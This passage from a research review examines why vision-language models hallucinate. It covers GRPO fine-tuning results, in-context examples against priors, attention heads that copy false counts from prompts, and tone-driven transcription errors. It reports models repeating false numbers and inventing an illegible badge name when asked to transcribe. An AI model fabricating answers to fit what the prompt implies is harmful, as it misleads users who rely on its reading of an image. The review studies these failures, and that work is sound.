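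They interpret the drop as a sign that models rely on the text of the question, but most of it probably comes from the changed questions being harder. In their control experiment, the six smaller open models answered only 5% to 9% of the original questions correctly without the image, so clues in the text can't explain falls of 25 to 40 points when the questions changed. Even Gemini struggled, since human reviewers corrected 42.8% of the answers it had written to its own hardest questions.

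When a model answers wrongly, it could still be guessing from the text. Researchers could test this by counting how often the model gives the same wrong answer with and without the image.

### Format or grounding?

Singla and colleagues then trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO (group relative preference optimization), a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers $y_i$ to one request $x$, and a rule scores each. In simplified form, the loss is

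$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \hat{A}_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

where $\hat{A}_i$ is the answer's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one of four answers is right and scores 1 while the others score 0, the right one has $\hat{A} = 1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. Training makes the right answer more probable and the wrong ones less so.

Singla and colleagues trained a separate version of the model for each kind of new question. They kept the image encoder frozen and used a score that rewarded answers that were correct and in the required format. Accuracy on 100 held-out images rose by 17 to 27 points. On the hardest questions, it rose from 21.5% to 39.3%.

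Some of this could come from better formatting, so Singla and colleagues also tested the models on about 200 questions from sources not used in the benchmark. The original model got 40.9% right, and the four trained versions got between 48.6% and 58.4%. The researchers take this as evidence of better grounding, because the training did not target these sources.

The gains show that the model learned more than the quirks of one benchmark, but a learned answer format can also carry over to new questions. The new questions were also open-ended, and the same program extracted the answers, so a model that had learned to finish its reasoning and state a clear answer would do better on both sets. A stronger test would also run the model without the image before and after training. If accuracy rose only with the image, formatting alone would be an unlikely explanation.

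### When the model can see but follows the text

In *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested newer open models on images edited to contradict what the models had learned to expect. Given an image of a three-legged peacock, a model gave the leg count as "2". The researchers then added worked examples to the prompt, such as a five-legged dog with its correct leg count, without changing the model's weights.

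With 16 examples, accuracy on a mixture of normal and edited images rose from 44.1% to 74.5% for Qwen3.5-27B and from 75.2% to 86.6% for Gemma-4-31B. The largest Qwen3-VL improved by 27.2 points on edited images but only 2.9 on normal ones, partly because normal images left less room for improvement. Examples can't improve a model's vision encoder, so the visual information must already have been available for many of the questions the models first got wrong.

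A false statement in the prompt can have the same effect as a learned expectation. In *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Rudman, Golovanevsky and colleagues (2026) asked three models of about 7 billion parameters to count the objects in images, and kept only the images that the models counted correctly. They then asked the models to describe more objects than the image contained, for instance "Describe the four waterlilies" when there were three.

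The models usually gave the true number when there were two to four objects, but with more than four they increasingly repeated the false number in the prompt, at rates approaching 80% to 90%. One model described fifty-nine cats in a picture of nine. The models' confidence in their counts also fell when there were more objects, so weaker visual evidence may have made the prompt more influential.

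To find the mechanism, the researchers looked at attention heads, the small units that move information between positions in the input. They replaced each head's output with its average, which removes what it contributes about the particular input, and noted which replacements restored the true count. Disabling the most important heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models, gave these results:

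| Model | Repeated the false number, before → after | Gave the true number, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision | 42.6 → 1.4% | 45.7 → 77.8% |
| Qwen2-VL | 56.5 → 3.2% | 37.7 → 70.7% |
| Janus-Pro | 64.1 → 10.2% | 30.5 → 70.9% |

Disabling randomly chosen heads in the same layers had little effect. The heads that mattered for counting also mattered for false colours. POPE scores stayed the same or rose by a point. These models could evidently count the objects, but a few heads copied the wrong number from the prompt.

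A model can invent an answer even when the request contains no false statement. In *Tone Matters*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) made images in which a name or a time is illegible. One model said the name on a badge was not clearly visible when asked, but gave "NATL GEOGRAPHIC" when told to transcribe it accurately. Hallucination rose sharply in all three open models they tested, including Qwen3-VL-8B, when the prompt changed from a yes-or-no question to a request to transcribe. In the badge example, the model gave the kind of answer the user asked for without grounding it in the image.

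### Can these errors be traced to instruction data?

With LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, researchers could change the tuning answers, keep the rest of the model the same, and measure the effect on hallucination. Current models go through more training stages, and developers rarely publish all the data. Wang and colleagues could not check how often particular patterns appeared in their models' training data, so they had to infer from the models' answers which patterns the models had learned.

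A successful repair doesn't show what caused the problem either. DPO makes a model reject false premises whether it learned to accept them from image instructions, text-only conversations or ordinary web text. Image instructions are a plausible source for LLaVA-1.5, because their questions are mostly about things in the picture. The model accepted almost every false premise in CP-Bench, which is consistent with it rarely having been trained to reject one. But no experiment in this group compares LLaVA-1.5 with its own captioning model.

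LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen2-VL have different encoders but are built on the same language model, Qwen2, and they share five of the ten attention heads most responsible for copying. Rudman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour comes largely from the language model. They also cite evidence that fine-tuning tends to amplify mechanisms a model already has, so visual instruction tuning could still have strengthened the copying.

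Instruction data are one likely source of hallucination among several in current models, and the published evidence doesn't show how large their share is. Later training matters too. A small Qwen3-VL model, which had much heavier training after its initial stages, avoided 81.6% of HalluScope's false premises without any special repair. A developer that keeps a copy of its model from each training stage could run HalluScope on every copy to find when the model starts accepting false premises and when it begins to do so less often.
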